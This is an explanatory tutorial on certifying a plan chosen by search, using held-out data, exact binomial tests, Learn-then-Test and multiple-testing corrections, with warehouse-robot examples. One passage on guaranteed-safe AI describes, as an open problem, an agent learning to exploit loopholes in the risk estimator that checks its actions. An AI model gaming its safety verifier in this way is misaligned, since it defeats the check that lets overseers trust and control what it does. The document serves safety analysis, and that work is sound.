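# Certifying a selected plan on held-out data with Learn-then-Test and conformal risk control

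## Why the plan that looks safest in a search is often less safe than it looks

A planner, usually a computer program, generates many candidate plans, estimates from trial runs or simulations how often each one leads to harm, and picks one whose estimate is acceptably low. That estimate tends to be too low, because the search favors plans whose harm the trials happened to understate. Certification is a statistical check on whether the chosen plan is safe enough to carry out, using held-out data that played no part in the search. Several methods do this with a stated error rate, including Learn-then-Test, which tests a list of candidates, and conformal risk control, which sets how cautious a single adjustable plan should be.

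A plan here is a fixed policy or course of action that someone can run repeatedly and judge on each run. It might be a warehouse robot's rule for choosing routes, where each delivery is a run and a collision is harm. In the simplest case, each run either ends in harm or does not, and the plan's harm probability, or true risk, is the chance that a new run ends in harm. A planner cannot observe this probability directly and can only estimate it from the share of trial runs that ended in harm.

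The risk budget (alpha), set here at 2 percent, is the highest acceptable probability that a plan does harm in use. The error level (delta), set here at 5 percent, is the accepted chance that the checking procedure certifies a plan whose true risk exceeds the budget. A certificate is the statement that a plan's true risk is within budget, together with the kind of guarantee that supports it.

Search data are the runs the planner uses to generate, compare and choose plans. Certification data are independent runs that it keeps out of the search and uses only to test or calibrate. Certification data are also called the holdout set or the calibration set. The split resembles the one between training and test sets in machine learning.

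### A thousand bad plans and one clean record

Suppose a planner has 1,000 candidate plans, each with a true risk of 5 percent. The risk budget is 2 percent, so none of them is acceptable. The planner has no access to the true risks, so it gives each plan its own 100 trial runs and picks the plan with the fewest harms.

Suppose a search tests 1,000 plans, each with a true harm probability of 5 percent, and gives each plan its own 100 independent runs. A typical plan will show about five harms, but each plan has a 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent, chance of showing none. About six of the 1,000 plans should therefore show no harm by luck, and the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.95^100)^1000, or about 99.7 percent. So a search that picks the plan with the fewest harms will almost always select one with an estimated risk of zero and a true risk of 5 percent.

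Each of the 1,000 estimates is unbiased on its own. If the planner repeated the 100 runs of any one plan many times, the estimates would average 5 percent. The error comes from picking the lowest of the 1,000 estimates.

Longer trials help. With 1,000 runs for each of the thousand plans, the chance that any plan shows a harm rate of 2 percent or less drops below one in a thousand. But the search then needs a million runs instead of 100,000, and the winning plan still appears to have a 3 percent harm rate when its true rate is 5 percent.

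### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and described it for decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. It showed that the chosen option should turn out worse than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning neither too high nor too low on average.

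The proof is short. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives it for values, where higher is better; for harm the signs turn round. Compare two plans: the chosen plan, which has the lowest estimate, and the safest plan, which has the lowest true risk. They may or may not be the same plan. Then

estimate(chosen) − risk(chosen) ≤ estimate(chosen) − risk(safest) ≤ estimate(safest) − risk(safest).

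The left inequality holds because no plan has a lower true risk than the safest one, and the right holds because no plan has a lower estimate than the chosen one. The safest plan is the same whatever the data show, so its estimation error averages zero over all the ways the trial runs could have come out. The chosen plan's error therefore averages zero or less, so its estimate is on average too low, or at best correct. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) reaches the same conclusion from Jensen's inequality and relates the bias to overfitting, the tendency of a fitted model to do better on its training data than on new data.

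In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, which Ben-Haim reproduces, the options have equal true value and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The winner's estimate is too favourable by 0.85 standard deviations on average with three options and by 1.54 with ten, and the gap keeps growing, more and more slowly, as options are added. In the thousand-plan example, one standard deviation of an estimate is about 2.2 percentage points, so a clean record makes the winning plan look safer than it is by about 2.3 standard deviations. The gap would be larger if an estimate could fall below zero.

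Expected disappointment is largest when the options are equally good. If one option is much better than the rest, the search will usually find it, and there is less room for luck. However, this reduces the disappointment by less than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in that paper's simulation results. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, rather than 0.22. That is a substantial bias, given that the decision maker picks the truly best option 73 percent of the time. A planner that keeps refining its leading candidates is likely to end up with many near-ties, which brings it close to the worst case.

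Choosing the plan with the cleanest record is still reasonable, since it may well be the best one available, but that record is no longer a fair measure of the plan's risk. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in a post also titled *The optimizer's curse*, attributes the problem to the naive estimate, which is too optimistic about an option selected because it looked good. He also compares this to the winner's curse in auctions and tenders, where the contractor who bids lowest has probably underestimated the cost.

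Smith and Winkler's remedy was to combine each estimate with a prior belief about how good such options usually are. This Bayesian adjustment pulls extreme estimates back towards typical values. It works if the prior is right, but Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from. Estimating the chosen plan's safety from fresh runs doesn't require a prior.

### Choosing for reward, with harm as a constraint

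Most planners look for the highest reward, such as deliveries per hour, among the plans whose harm is within budget. The curse still affects them, even though they never look for the lowest harm estimate. Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, explain why for a planner that compares each strategy's estimated average cost with a budget. The strategies that pass are disproportionately those whose cost the data understated, so the best performer among them tends to have an understated cost too.

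If each of the thousand plans has a true risk of 5 percent, each has about a 12 percent chance of showing two harms or fewer in 100 runs. About 118 of them will then appear to meet the 2 percent budget, though none does. If the planner picks the most rewarding of these, and reward is unrelated to luck in the trials, the chosen plan's estimated risk will average about 1.6 percent, while its true risk is still 5 percent. When riskier plans also earn more, as they often do, the planner is even more likely to pick a plan that passed by luck.

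Operations researchers call this a chance-constrained problem, in which the goal is to maximise a reward or minimise a cost while limiting the probability that something goes wrong. *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Deo and Murthy, 2025) lists applications including power grids, ambulance placement, cloud computing and call-centre staffing. The limit applies to a probability because a plan can have a good average and still fail often. Kim and Jang construct two strategies with the same average cost at each stage and in total, but one overruns its budget in half of all runs and the other in a quarter.

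Planners seldom know the probability in the constraint, so they commonly replace it with a frequency in a sample. *N(CO)²* (2026), on route planning under uncertainty, estimates a path's chance of failure as the share of N sampled scenarios in which the path's cost exceeds its budget. For a path chosen in advance, this estimate approaches the true probability as N grows, but very small risks remain a problem. Deo and Murthy point out that a plan that fails less than once in N runs will on average produce less than one failure in the sample, so its estimated risk can easily be zero. In their transport example, with 1,000 observations, the optimised solutions fell well short of the required reliability whenever the allowed risk was below 1 percent.

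### What shared scenarios change

In the thousand-plan example, each plan had its own 100 runs. In practice, a planner often tests all candidates on the same scenarios, with the same weather, traffic and customer requests. This weakens the curse, because scenarios that happen to be easy raise every plan's score and give no plan an edge.

Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low. The winner's estimate is too high 75 percent of the time if the errors are independent, but only 50 percent of the time if they always agree, in which case the bias disappears. Likewise, if all 1,000 plans failed in exactly the same scenarios, they would have the same results on a shared set of 100, and the chance that at least one shows no failures would fall from 99.7 percent to 0.6 percent.

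Real plans differ in which scenarios they fail in, and a powerful search can find a plan that happens to suit the sampled scenarios. Dumouchelle, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most*. One of their test problems is to choose from 100 items to maximise profit while keeping the items' uncertain weights within ten capacity limits (a knapsack problem). They used a commercial solver to find the most profitable selection that met the limits in at least 90, 95 or 99 percent of 1,000 shared scenarios, equivalent to risk budgets of 10, 5 and 1 percent. They then checked each solution on a million new scenarios. Only 5 of 20 solutions stayed within the 10 percent budget, 1 of 20 within the 5 percent budget, and none within the 1 percent budget.

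With 10,000 shared scenarios, the success rates rose to 95, 70 and 30 percent. Part of that improvement had little to do with better estimates, because the solver often reached its one-hour limit on the larger problem and returned a more conservative solution than the optimum. A solution that misses its budget even slightly also counts as a failure. Still, these rates are strong evidence that sharing scenarios does not by itself make a plan found by search safe.

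### Harm bounds in proposals for guaranteed-safe AI

Some plans for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees also pair a proposer with a risk check. Dalrymple and colleagues set out such a programme in 2024 under the name "guaranteed safe AI". *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the design as a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model may be a distribution over hypotheses that explain the data. The safety specification defines which states of the world are unacceptable, and the verifier checks whether a proposed policy or action violates it.

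Bengio and colleagues look for a way for the verifier to put an upper bound on the probability of harm, treated as an event that either happens or does not, so that the system can reject any action whose bound is too high. Roughly, the verifier collects the theories of the world that remain plausible given the data and uses the most pessimistic forecast among them. This assumes that the prior gives the true theory some weight. The bounds also apply to single actions, and small risks add up over a run. Bengio and colleagues note that a 10 percent chance of harm at each of 25 steps comes to about 93 percent overall.

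In an experiment by Bengio and colleagues, an agent chose among ten actions, some of which could set off an explosion. When the verifier used only a few leading theories, it usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true probability of harm was 50 percent. An agent that proposes many actions and carries out those that pass is searching, and its search will find actions whose risk the verifier underestimates. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent has not learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator. Fresh runs reveal when a plan looked safe only by luck, but runs simulated with a faulty world model will repeat the model's errors.

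### P-values, exchangeable runs and two kinds of guarantee

Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) address the same problem in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, where they choose settings for a trained AI model, such as the confidence threshold below which it hands a case to a person. The setting with the lowest measured risk may rank first because of sampling luck, especially when data are scarce. They therefore set a tolerated level of risk and test whether the data rule out a true risk above that level for each candidate.

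A p-value is a number computed from data that, if the plan is unsafe, falls below any level u with probability at most u. An unsafe plan therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of getting a p-value below 0.05, and a very small p-value is strong evidence that the plan is within budget. This assumes that the plan was chosen without using the test data. Among 1,000 unsafe plans, as many as 50 on average could get a p-value below 0.05 by chance, so a planner that reports only the smallest p-value can make an unsafe plan look safe, which is another instance of the optimizer's curse.

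A set of runs is exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent runs from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are scenarios drawn at random without replacement from a fixed pool, although these are not independent. Runs of a robot whose brakes are wearing out are not exchangeable, because later runs are more likely to end in harm. Selection can also destroy exchangeability. The planner chose the winning plan because its 100 search runs contained no harm, but the plan's next run has a 5 percent chance of ending in harm.

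A certificate provides one of two guarantees. The first is that the true risk is within budget with probability at least 1 − delta. In the running example, there is at most a 5 percent chance that the certification data lead the procedure to certify a plan with a true risk above 2 percent. The second is that the expected loss is within budget, averaged over both the draw of the certification data and the next run. The loss is 1 for a run that ends in harm and 0 otherwise, or a graded score if some harms are worse than others.

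Neither guarantee implies the other. Suppose a procedure always delivers a plan, and the plan's true risk is 1 percent nine times out of ten and 11 percent the tenth time. The average risk is exactly 2 percent, so the average guarantee holds, but the plan exceeds the risk budget 10 percent of the time, twice as often as the error level allows. A procedure whose plan has a true risk of 1.9 percent in 95 cases out of 100 and 50 percent in the other five meets the high-probability guarantee, yet its average risk is about 4.3 percent. The average guarantee may be enough for an operator who calibrates afresh at hundreds of sites. An operator who calibrates once and then runs the same plan thousands of times has more reason to want the high-probability guarantee, because a single unlucky calibration would affect every run.

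## Testing one chosen plan on data the search never saw

An operator who wants the high-probability guarantee for a single plan can get it from one ordinary statistical test, as long as the test uses runs that had no influence on the choice of plan. The statistics date from the 1930s. Most of the difficulty lies in keeping the steps in order:

1. Define harm, and fix the risk budget, the error level and the number of certification runs.
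2. Set the certification data aside.
3. Search on the remaining data, generating, comparing and revising as many plans as time allows.
4. Freeze one plan, including every threshold and setting that affects what it does.
5. Run the frozen plan on the certification data and count the runs that end in harm.
6. Certify the plan if the count is low enough, and otherwise refuse.

For a warehouse robot, the certification data might be logged orders and floor traffic that the planner replays in a simulator, or real deliveries that the robot makes after step 4.

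In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), Thomas, da Silva and colleagues built a separate safety test of this kind into a family of learning algorithms they called Seldonian. These algorithms return "no solution found" when the candidate fails the test. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same design to fine-tuning language models.

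A refusal means that the evidence was too weak, which can happen even when the plan is good, so the operator needs a fallback. *SNPL* (2025) studies how to improve a decision policy with several goals at once. Its data-splitting method keeps the existing policy if the new one fails on any safety measure. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not suit applications where the system must produce a new decision regardless of the evidence.

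### Why the number of plans searched does not matter

Suppose the search data S and the certification data C are independent. The search, however complicated, is a rule that turns S into a plan, so the plan is fixed once S is known. Because C is independent of S, knowing S doesn't change the distribution of C. The number of harms in C therefore has the same distribution as it would for a plan fixed in advance, and an ordinary test for a single plan is valid.

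In symbols, let r be the chosen plan's true risk. The test certifies an unsafe plan with probability at most delta for every possible value of S, so

P(certify and r > alpha) = E[ P(certify | S) × 1{r > alpha} ] ≤ delta × P(r > alpha) ≤ delta,

where 1{r > alpha} equals 1 if the chosen plan is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and the expectation averages over S. The number of plans searched appears nowhere in the argument. The search can also use random numbers, provided that they are independent of C.

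Among the thousand bad plans in the previous section, the search almost always found one with a clean record, even though its true risk was 5 percent. But if that plan then has to complete 149 new runs without harm, its chance of passing is 0.95^149, or about 1 in 2,000.

The guarantee can disappear if an algorithm searches and tests on the same data. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues showed in an earlier preprint, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), that the algorithm's chance of returning an unsafe solution can then be as large as delta times the number of candidates, up to a maximum of 1. With delta at 5 percent, 20 candidates are enough to reach that maximum.

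The same argument supports more elaborate procedures. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) randomly divides a log into halves, generates candidates on one half, and tests them on the other, the calibration half. Its guarantee covers any finite set of candidates generated without the calibration half. The search also includes a constraint meant to keep candidates within the safety limit, but that constraint provides no guarantee by itself. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, split the data into one part to train a model, one to fix the candidate settings and the limits, and one, used only once, to certify.

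Scientists face a similar choice when testing a hypothesis. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) compares holding out data with preregistration, in which researchers commit to their hypotheses and methods before a study begins. Preregistration keeps the statistics valid but stops researchers from exploring the data for ideas. Holding out some data lets them explore the rest and still run a valid test, but an ordinary holdout set can be used for only one test.

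### The exact binomial test

If a frozen plan has true risk r, the number of harms in n independent runs follows a binomial distribution. Let F(k; n, r) be the probability of k harms or fewer:

F(k; n, r) = sum over j from 0 to k of C(n, j) r^j (1 − r)^(n−j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of n. If the certification data contain k harms, the p-value is F(k; n, alpha), the probability that a plan exactly at the budget would do at least as well. The operator certifies the plan if this p-value is at most delta.

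The calculation uses a risk of exactly alpha, although an unsafe plan could have any higher risk. Farzaneh and Simeone explain that alpha is the hardest case because the chance of seeing k harms or fewer falls as the true risk rises. If the test rarely certifies a plan with risk alpha, it certifies riskier plans even more rarely.

The same test can produce an upper confidence bound on the true risk. The Clopper–Pearson bound (1934) is the value u at which F(k; n, u) = delta. If every run ends in harm, the bound is 1. The p-value is at most delta exactly when this bound is at most alpha, so the two methods reach the same decision (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Available Guardrails*).

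Suppose a plan causes 4 harms in 500 certification runs. Its observed harm rate is 0.8 percent, the p-value against a 2 percent budget is 0.028, and the 95 percent upper bound on the harm rate is 1.8 percent, so the plan passes. With 5 harms, the p-value is 0.065 and the bound is about 2.1 percent, so the operator refuses the plan, even though the observed rate of 1 percent is half the budget.

General-purpose bounds can require far more data than necessary when harm is rare. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard choice for averages of bounded quantities, gives a p-value of exp(−2n × alpha²) after n harm-free runs. At a 2 percent budget, it needs 3,745 harm-free runs to bring the p-value down to 5 percent, while the exact test needs 149. For graded losses between 0 and 1, where the binomial formula does not apply, *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) uses the Hoeffding–Bentkus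 bound, a tighter combination of two inequalities. When every loss is zero, this bound gives the same p-value as the exact test.

Student's t-test is another common shortcut, and Thomas and colleagues use it in some of their algorithms because it needs far less data. In their synthetic hiring example, the Hoeffding version needed about 300,000 data points to return a solution more than half the time, while the t-test version needed about 10,000. But the t-test assumes the sample average is roughly normally distributed, which is a bad assumption when harm is rare. If no run causes harm, the sample variance is zero, so the t-test's upper bound on the risk is also zero, however many runs there were. Yet a plan with a true risk of 5 percent has a 36 percent chance of completing 20 runs without harm.

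### How many harm-free runs a certificate needs

With no harms, the exact p-value is (1 − alpha)^n. Setting this to at most delta and taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(delta) / ln(1 − alpha).

At a 5 percent error level, n is 149 for a 2 percent budget, 2,995 for a 0.1 percent budget, and 29,956 for a 0.01 percent budget. At this error level, n is always close to 3 divided by the budget, so a budget ten times smaller needs about ten times as many runs. If each run takes ten minutes, 149 runs take about a day, and 29,956 take almost seven months.

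Lowering the error level delta from 5 percent to 1 percent raises the number of clean runs required for a 2 percent risk budget from 149 to 228. An operator can therefore get a more convincing certificate with relatively few extra runs, but certifying a much lower risk takes many more, however good the plan is.

### The chance that a good plan passes

These are the smallest tests that can certify anything, and good plans often fail them. A plan with a true risk of 0.5 percent, a quarter of the budget, has a probability of 0.995^149, or about 47 percent, of completing 149 runs without harm.

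A longer test can tolerate a few harms and so passes good plans more often. For any true risk r, the chance of passing is F(k; n, r), with k the largest number of harms for which the p-value is still at most delta. Priye and colleagues checked this formula in 432 simulated settings and found that its predictions were off by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. An operator can use it to plan the test before collecting any certification data. For a 2 percent budget and a 5 percent error level, it gives:

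| Certification runs | Maximum harms | Chance of passing at 0.5% true risk | At 1% | At 1.5% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 47% | 22% | 11% | 4.9% |
| 500 | 4 | 89% | 44% | 13% | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 12 | over 99% | 79% | 27% | 3.8% |

The last column gives the maximum chance that a plan just over the budget passes. It is below 5 percent because the number of harms must be a whole number. For the same reason, a few extra runs can make a large difference. A 300-run test allows only one harm and passes a plan with a 0.5 percent harm rate 56 percent of the time, while a 313-run test allows two harms and passes the same plan 79 percent of the time.

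A plan whose risk is just under the limit takes far more data to certify. In an example from Priye and colleagues, a system with a 10 percent error limit needs a separate certificate for each of fifty groups of cases. If the true error rate is 5 percent, each group needs 450 examples for an 80 percent chance of passing, but if it is 9 percent, each needs 13,407. A planner should therefore account for the test while it searches. With 500 certification runs, a plan with 1.5 percent risk and slightly higher reward may be a worse choice than one with 0.5 percent risk, because the riskier plan will probably fail. Thomas and colleagues use a search that estimates from its own data whether a candidate will pass the test, and their t-test version doubles the safety margin to avoid submitting candidates that only just seem good enough.

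The share of certified plans that are unsafe depends on the chance of passing and on which plans the search submits, so it can exceed the test's 5 percent error level. Suppose nine out of ten submitted plans are unsafe, with a true risk just over 2 percent, and the rest have a true risk of 0.5 percent. With the 149-run test, nearly half of all certificates would go to unsafe plans. With the 500-run test, the share falls to about 22 percent, mostly because more of the safe plans pass.

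For very rare harm, the clean-record test has the same weakness and needs many more runs. The chance of passing depends almost entirely on the ratio of the true risk to the budget, so a plan whose true risk is a quarter of a 0.01 percent budget also has a 47 percent chance of completing the 29,956 runs without harm. Raising that chance to 89 percent takes a test of about 100,000 runs that allows up to four harms. If the runs are real and the harm is serious, the operator may be unwilling to accept even one harm in a test.

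### Dividing the runs between search and certification

Reserving more runs for certification makes it easier to prove that a good plan is good, but it leaves fewer runs for finding one. The error guarantee holds for any division made in advance.

Suppose there are 1,000 runs in total and ten candidate plans. One has a true risk of 0.5 percent and the other nine have 5 percent. The search gives each plan an equal number of its own runs, picks the one with the fewest harms and breaks ties at random. The operator then tests the chosen plan on all the remaining runs. The chance of finding and certifying the good plan is:

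| Search runs | Certification runs | Chance of choosing the good plan | Chance that it then passes | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 800 | 25% | 99% | 25% |
| 500 | 500 | 60% | 89% | 53% |
| 600 | 400 | 68% | 86% | 59% |
| 800 | 200 | 80% | 37% | 30% |

In all four cases, if the search mistakenly picks a plan with 5 percent risk, that plan has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing. Dividing the data poorly wastes it but does not make the certificate less reliable.

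The best split between search and certification data depends on the problem. Thomas and colleagues use 20 percent of the data to choose a candidate and 80 percent for the safety test, while *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* splits its log equally. One reasonable approach is to first calculate how many certification runs would give a plan of the hoped-for quality a good chance of passing, then use the rest for the search. If too few runs remain for a useful search, the operator needs more data or a less demanding budget.

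Splitting the search data again, with one part for generating candidates and the other for choosing among them, can also help. This reduces the optimizer's curse within the search, so the search yields better plans to test. Priye and colleagues tested the idea on the related problem of grouping cases so that a system can certify as much of its traffic as possible. Compared with a simple balanced grouping, choosing directly from noisy estimates raised the certified share by only 0.5 percentage points on average, while choosing on separate data raised it by 6 points. Compared with a stronger baseline, which put the groups in random order before balancing them, choosing on separate data gained only about 2 points on average, and the median gain was zero. The extra split also leaves less data for each task, so it doesn't always help.

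### How information leaks between the two data sets

The proof assumes that the certification data are independent of the chosen plan. A planner can break that assumption without opening the certification file, most easily through duplicated scenarios. Suppose that 75 of the 149 certification scenarios are copies of search scenarios that the chosen plan handled without harm, and that the plan behaves the same way on the copies. Only the other 74 provide new evidence. A plan with a true risk just over 2 percent would then pass about 22 percent of the time, instead of 5 percent.

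Duplicates within the certification data make the sample look larger than it is. If 149 runs cover only 50 distinct scenarios, and repeats always have the same outcome, a plan just over the budget can pass up to 36 percent of the time. Near-copies, such as several deliveries on the same shift or simulations that start from the same random seed, have a similar effect.

The usual remedy is to split by group instead of by row. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) keeps repeated prompts together in its safety and moderation tasks. In its document-ranking tasks, it selects one candidate per query so that related rows do not count as independent evidence. For the warehouse robot, this would mean assigning all of a day's deliveries to the same data set, and counting days as the independent units if deliveries on the same day tend to fail together.

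Tuning on the certification set is a more direct leak. An engineer might look at the failed runs, adjust the threshold at which the robot asks for help, and report the new result on the same data. The plan now depends on the certification data, so the proof no longer applies. Farzaneh and Simeone illustrate the effect with a simple classifier. They repeatedly split the data and chose a setting using the calibration part. Settings chosen for the lowest measured risk exceeded the risk limit more often than settings chosen by a rule that allowed for sampling error. Testing several plans, or retrying after a failure, requires one of the methods in later sections.

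After a model passes the test, teams often retrain it on all the available data before releasing it. The retrained model is a new plan, so the certificate doesn't cover it. Priye and colleagues avoid this by refitting their model on all the planning data before certification begins.

The number of runs must also stay fixed. Suppose a plan fails a 149-run test by causing one harm, and the operator adds 87 runs because a 236-run test allows one. Each test alone has an error rate below 5 percent, but with two chances to pass, a plan just over the budget passes about 7.5 percent of the time.

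Finally, the operator can invalidate the error guarantee by choosing delta after seeing the results. Angelopoulos and colleagues require the user to choose both alpha and delta in advance. If a plan gets a p-value of 0.065, for example, the operator cannot then declare an error level of 7 percent. Farzaneh and Simeone explain that a p-value only shows the level at which the test would have passed if someone had chosen that level beforehand.

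Changing the risk budget alpha after the test leaves the upper confidence bound valid for one frozen plan and a fixed number of runs. An operator can legitimately report that a plan failed certification at a budget of 2 percent but has a 95 percent upper bound of 2.1 percent. If the operator then raises the budget to 2.1 percent and calls the plan certified, the statistical statement is still correct, but the budget no longer limits anything because it was set to match the plan's result.

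Redefining harm is worse, because it changes the count. Suppose the 500-run test allows 4 harms, but the team always excuses up to two collisions afterwards as too minor to count. The test then allows 6 harms, and a plan just over the budget will pass about 13 percent of the time. If the team has good reasons to exclude minor collisions, it has to write that rule down before it sees which collisions occurred.

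One way to enforce these rules is to give the certification data to someone outside the search team. Nakkiran and Błasiok propose something similar for science, where researchers would give a journal their holdout data without looking at it and the journal would run the tests. New runs collected after the plan is frozen protect even better against leaks into the search, because the data do not exist during the search.

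## Testing several plans at once with Learn-then-Test

A single finalist can fail certification even when it is safe. A plan with a true risk of 1 percent, half the budget, fails the 500-run test more often than it passes. The operator could then test the runner-up, but each extra test gives an unsafe plan another chance to pass. If ten plans are all just over the 2 percent budget and each has its own 500 runs, the chance that at least one passes the single-plan test is about 25 percent.

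Learn-then-Test (LTT) accounts for these extra chances in advance. The operator brings a shortlist to certification and tests every plan on it, and LTT keeps the chance of certifying any unsafe plan at or below the error level. After seeing the results, the operator can choose the certified plan with the most deliveries per hour.

### The procedure

Angelopoulos and colleagues designed LTT for choosing the settings of trained models. For plans, the steps are:

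1. Fix a list of N candidate plans, the risk budget alpha and the error level delta.
2. For each plan j, state the null hypothesis H_j that its true risk R_j exceeds alpha. Rejecting H_j means certifying the plan.
3. Run each plan on the certification data and compute a valid p-value p_j.
4. Give the p-values to a multiple-testing procedure that controls the family-wise error rate at delta. This rate is the probability of certifying at least one unsafe plan.
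5. Choose any plan from the resulting certified set, or refuse if the set is empty.

In a simulator, all ten plans can replay the same 500 logged scenarios. Their p-values then tend to rise and fall together, but the multiple-testing procedures described below work under any dependence. Each real delivery tests only one plan, so dividing 500 deliveries among ten plans leaves 50 each. Even a plan with no failures in 50 runs has a p-value of 0.36, which is too high to certify it.

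### Why the operator may pick any certified plan

The main theorem of Angelopoulos and colleagues has two conditions: each p-value is valid, and the multiple-testing procedure controls the family-wise error rate at delta. Then

P(R_j ≤ alpha for every plan j in the certified set) ≥ 1 − delta.

An empty set counts as a success, because it contains no unsafe plan.

With probability at least 1 − delta, every plan in the certified set has true risk at most alpha. If the set contains a plan whose true risk exceeds alpha, the procedure has rejected a true null hypothesis. Because the procedure controls the family-wise error rate at level delta, the probability of any such false rejection is at most delta.

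The guarantee covers all the certified plans at once, so the operator can choose among them by any rule, including one that reuses the certification data. If every certified plan is within budget, so is the one with the most deliveries per hour.

The optimizer's curse still affects other figures from the same runs. The chosen plan's measured delivery rate is probably too high, because the operator chose the plan for that rate. Risk bounds for individual plans can also be too low. Suppose the operator picks the plan with the fewest harms out of ten, with 1 harm in 500 runs. A 95 percent upper bound computed from that plan's runs alone would be 0.9 percent, but it ignores the selection. If each of the ten bounds uses an error level of 0.5 percent instead, all ten hold together with 95 percent confidence, and the bound for this plan rises to about 1.5 percent.

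Farzaneh and Simeone also cover a looser criterion, control of the false discovery rate, which limits the expected share of unsafe plans among the certified ones. Procedures that meet this criterion usually certify more plans. The criterion does not suit an operator who will carry out only one of them, because the plan with the highest reward may well be unsafe.

### P-values for graded harm

For yes-or-no harm, the exact binomial p-value from the previous section serves in step 3. For graded losses, the risk budget limits the expected loss, and LTT can use the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value. With n runs and an average loss of m, it is

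p = min{ exp(−n × h(min(m, alpha), alpha)), e × P(Bin(n, alpha) ≤ ⌈n × m⌉) },

where h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)), Bin(n, alpha) is a binomial count with n runs and harm probability alpha, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The exponential term comes from a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality than the one in the previous section. The other term comes from an inequality by Bentkus, and its factor e, about 2.72, is the price of covering every loss distribution between 0 and 1.

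Suppose a team sets an expected-loss budget of 0.02 and scores an injury as 1 and a scraped shelf as 0.2. In 500 runs, a plan scrapes a shelf 12 times and injures no one, so its total loss is 2.4 and its average loss is 0.0048. The Hoeffding term is 0.0145 and the Bentkus term is 0.027. The p-value is the smaller of the two, 0.0145, so the plan would pass a single test at the 5 percent level.

For yes-or-no harm, the Bentkus term is the exact p-value multiplied by e. After 4 harms in 500 runs, the exact p-value is 0.028 and the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value is 0.076, so the plan is certified only under the exact test. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the exact binomial tail, without the factor of e, when they control a classifier's error rate.

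### Bonferroni: dividing the error level equally

The simplest multiple-testing procedure is the Bonferroni correction, which certifies plan j if p_j ≤ delta/N. Each unsafe plan passes with probability at most delta/N, and there are at most N of them, so the chance that any unsafe plan passes is at most N × delta/N = delta. This bound holds even if the p-values are dependent, and it doesn't require knowing which plans are promising.

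The correction makes the test stricter as the list grows. With 500 runs per plan, a 2 percent budget and a 5 percent error level, it gives:

| Plans on the list | Maximum harms in 500 runs | Chance of passing at 0.5% true risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 89% |
| 2 to 5 | 3 | 76% |
| 6 to 19 | 2 | 54% |
| 20 to 108 | 1 | 29% |
| 109 to 1,218 | 0 | 8% |

With more than 1,218 plans, even a clean record is not enough.

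Testing a short list of plans can still be worthwhile, even though each plan faces a stricter test. If two plans each have a true risk of 0.5 percent and are tested on separate sets of 500 runs, the chance that at least one passes is 94 percent, compared with 89 percent for a single finalist. The gain is smaller when both plans are tested on the same scenarios, because they tend to fail together.

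The number of runs needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. A plan that causes no harm in testing needs 149 runs to pass if it is the only one on the list, 263 if the list has ten plans, and 491 if it has a thousand. An operator could therefore test all 1,000 bad plans from the opening example with 500 runs each. Each has a true risk of 5 percent, so the chance that any of them completes its runs without harm is less than one in a hundred million. But a good plan on that list would also have only an 8 percent chance of passing, so it helps to shorten the list first using the search data.

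### Fixed sequence testing: why only the first unsafe plan matters

Fixed sequence testing avoids dividing the error level among the plans. The operator orders the plans before seeing any certification results, then tests them one at a time, each at the full level delta. Testing stops at the first failure, and every plan that passed is certified. With 500 runs, each plan can cause up to 4 harms and still pass, however long the list is.

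Let j* be the first unsafe plan in the order. If there is no unsafe plan, the procedure cannot make a false certification. Otherwise, every plan before j* is safe, so certifying those plans is no mistake. The procedure can reach a later plan only if j* has passed. Certifying any unsafe plan therefore requires certifying j*, and

P(at least one unsafe plan is certified) ≤ P(p_j* ≤ delta) ≤ delta.

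The later unsafe plans add nothing to the error, even if there are hundreds of them.

This argument requires stopping at the first failure. If the operator skipped a failed plan and kept testing at the full level delta, each unsafe plan could pass with probability up to delta, and the family-wise error rate could approach N × delta.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a version with several starting points, for cases where the safe candidates lie close together but nobody knows where. Each starting point gets an equal share of delta, and testing moves along the order from each one until a candidate fails. With two starting points, each gets 2.5 percent, which allows a candidate at most 3 harms in 500 runs.

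### Graphical testing: passing the error level on

Sequential graphical testing falls between these two extremes. Bretz, Maurer, Brannath and Posch developed it for clinical trials, where a team might test two major and two minor outcomes. Each plan j is a node in a graph and starts with a share delta_j of the error level, and the shares add up to delta. An arrow from plan i to plan j has a weight g_ij, the fraction of plan i's share that plan j receives if plan i passes. The weights on the arrows leaving any plan add up to at most 1.

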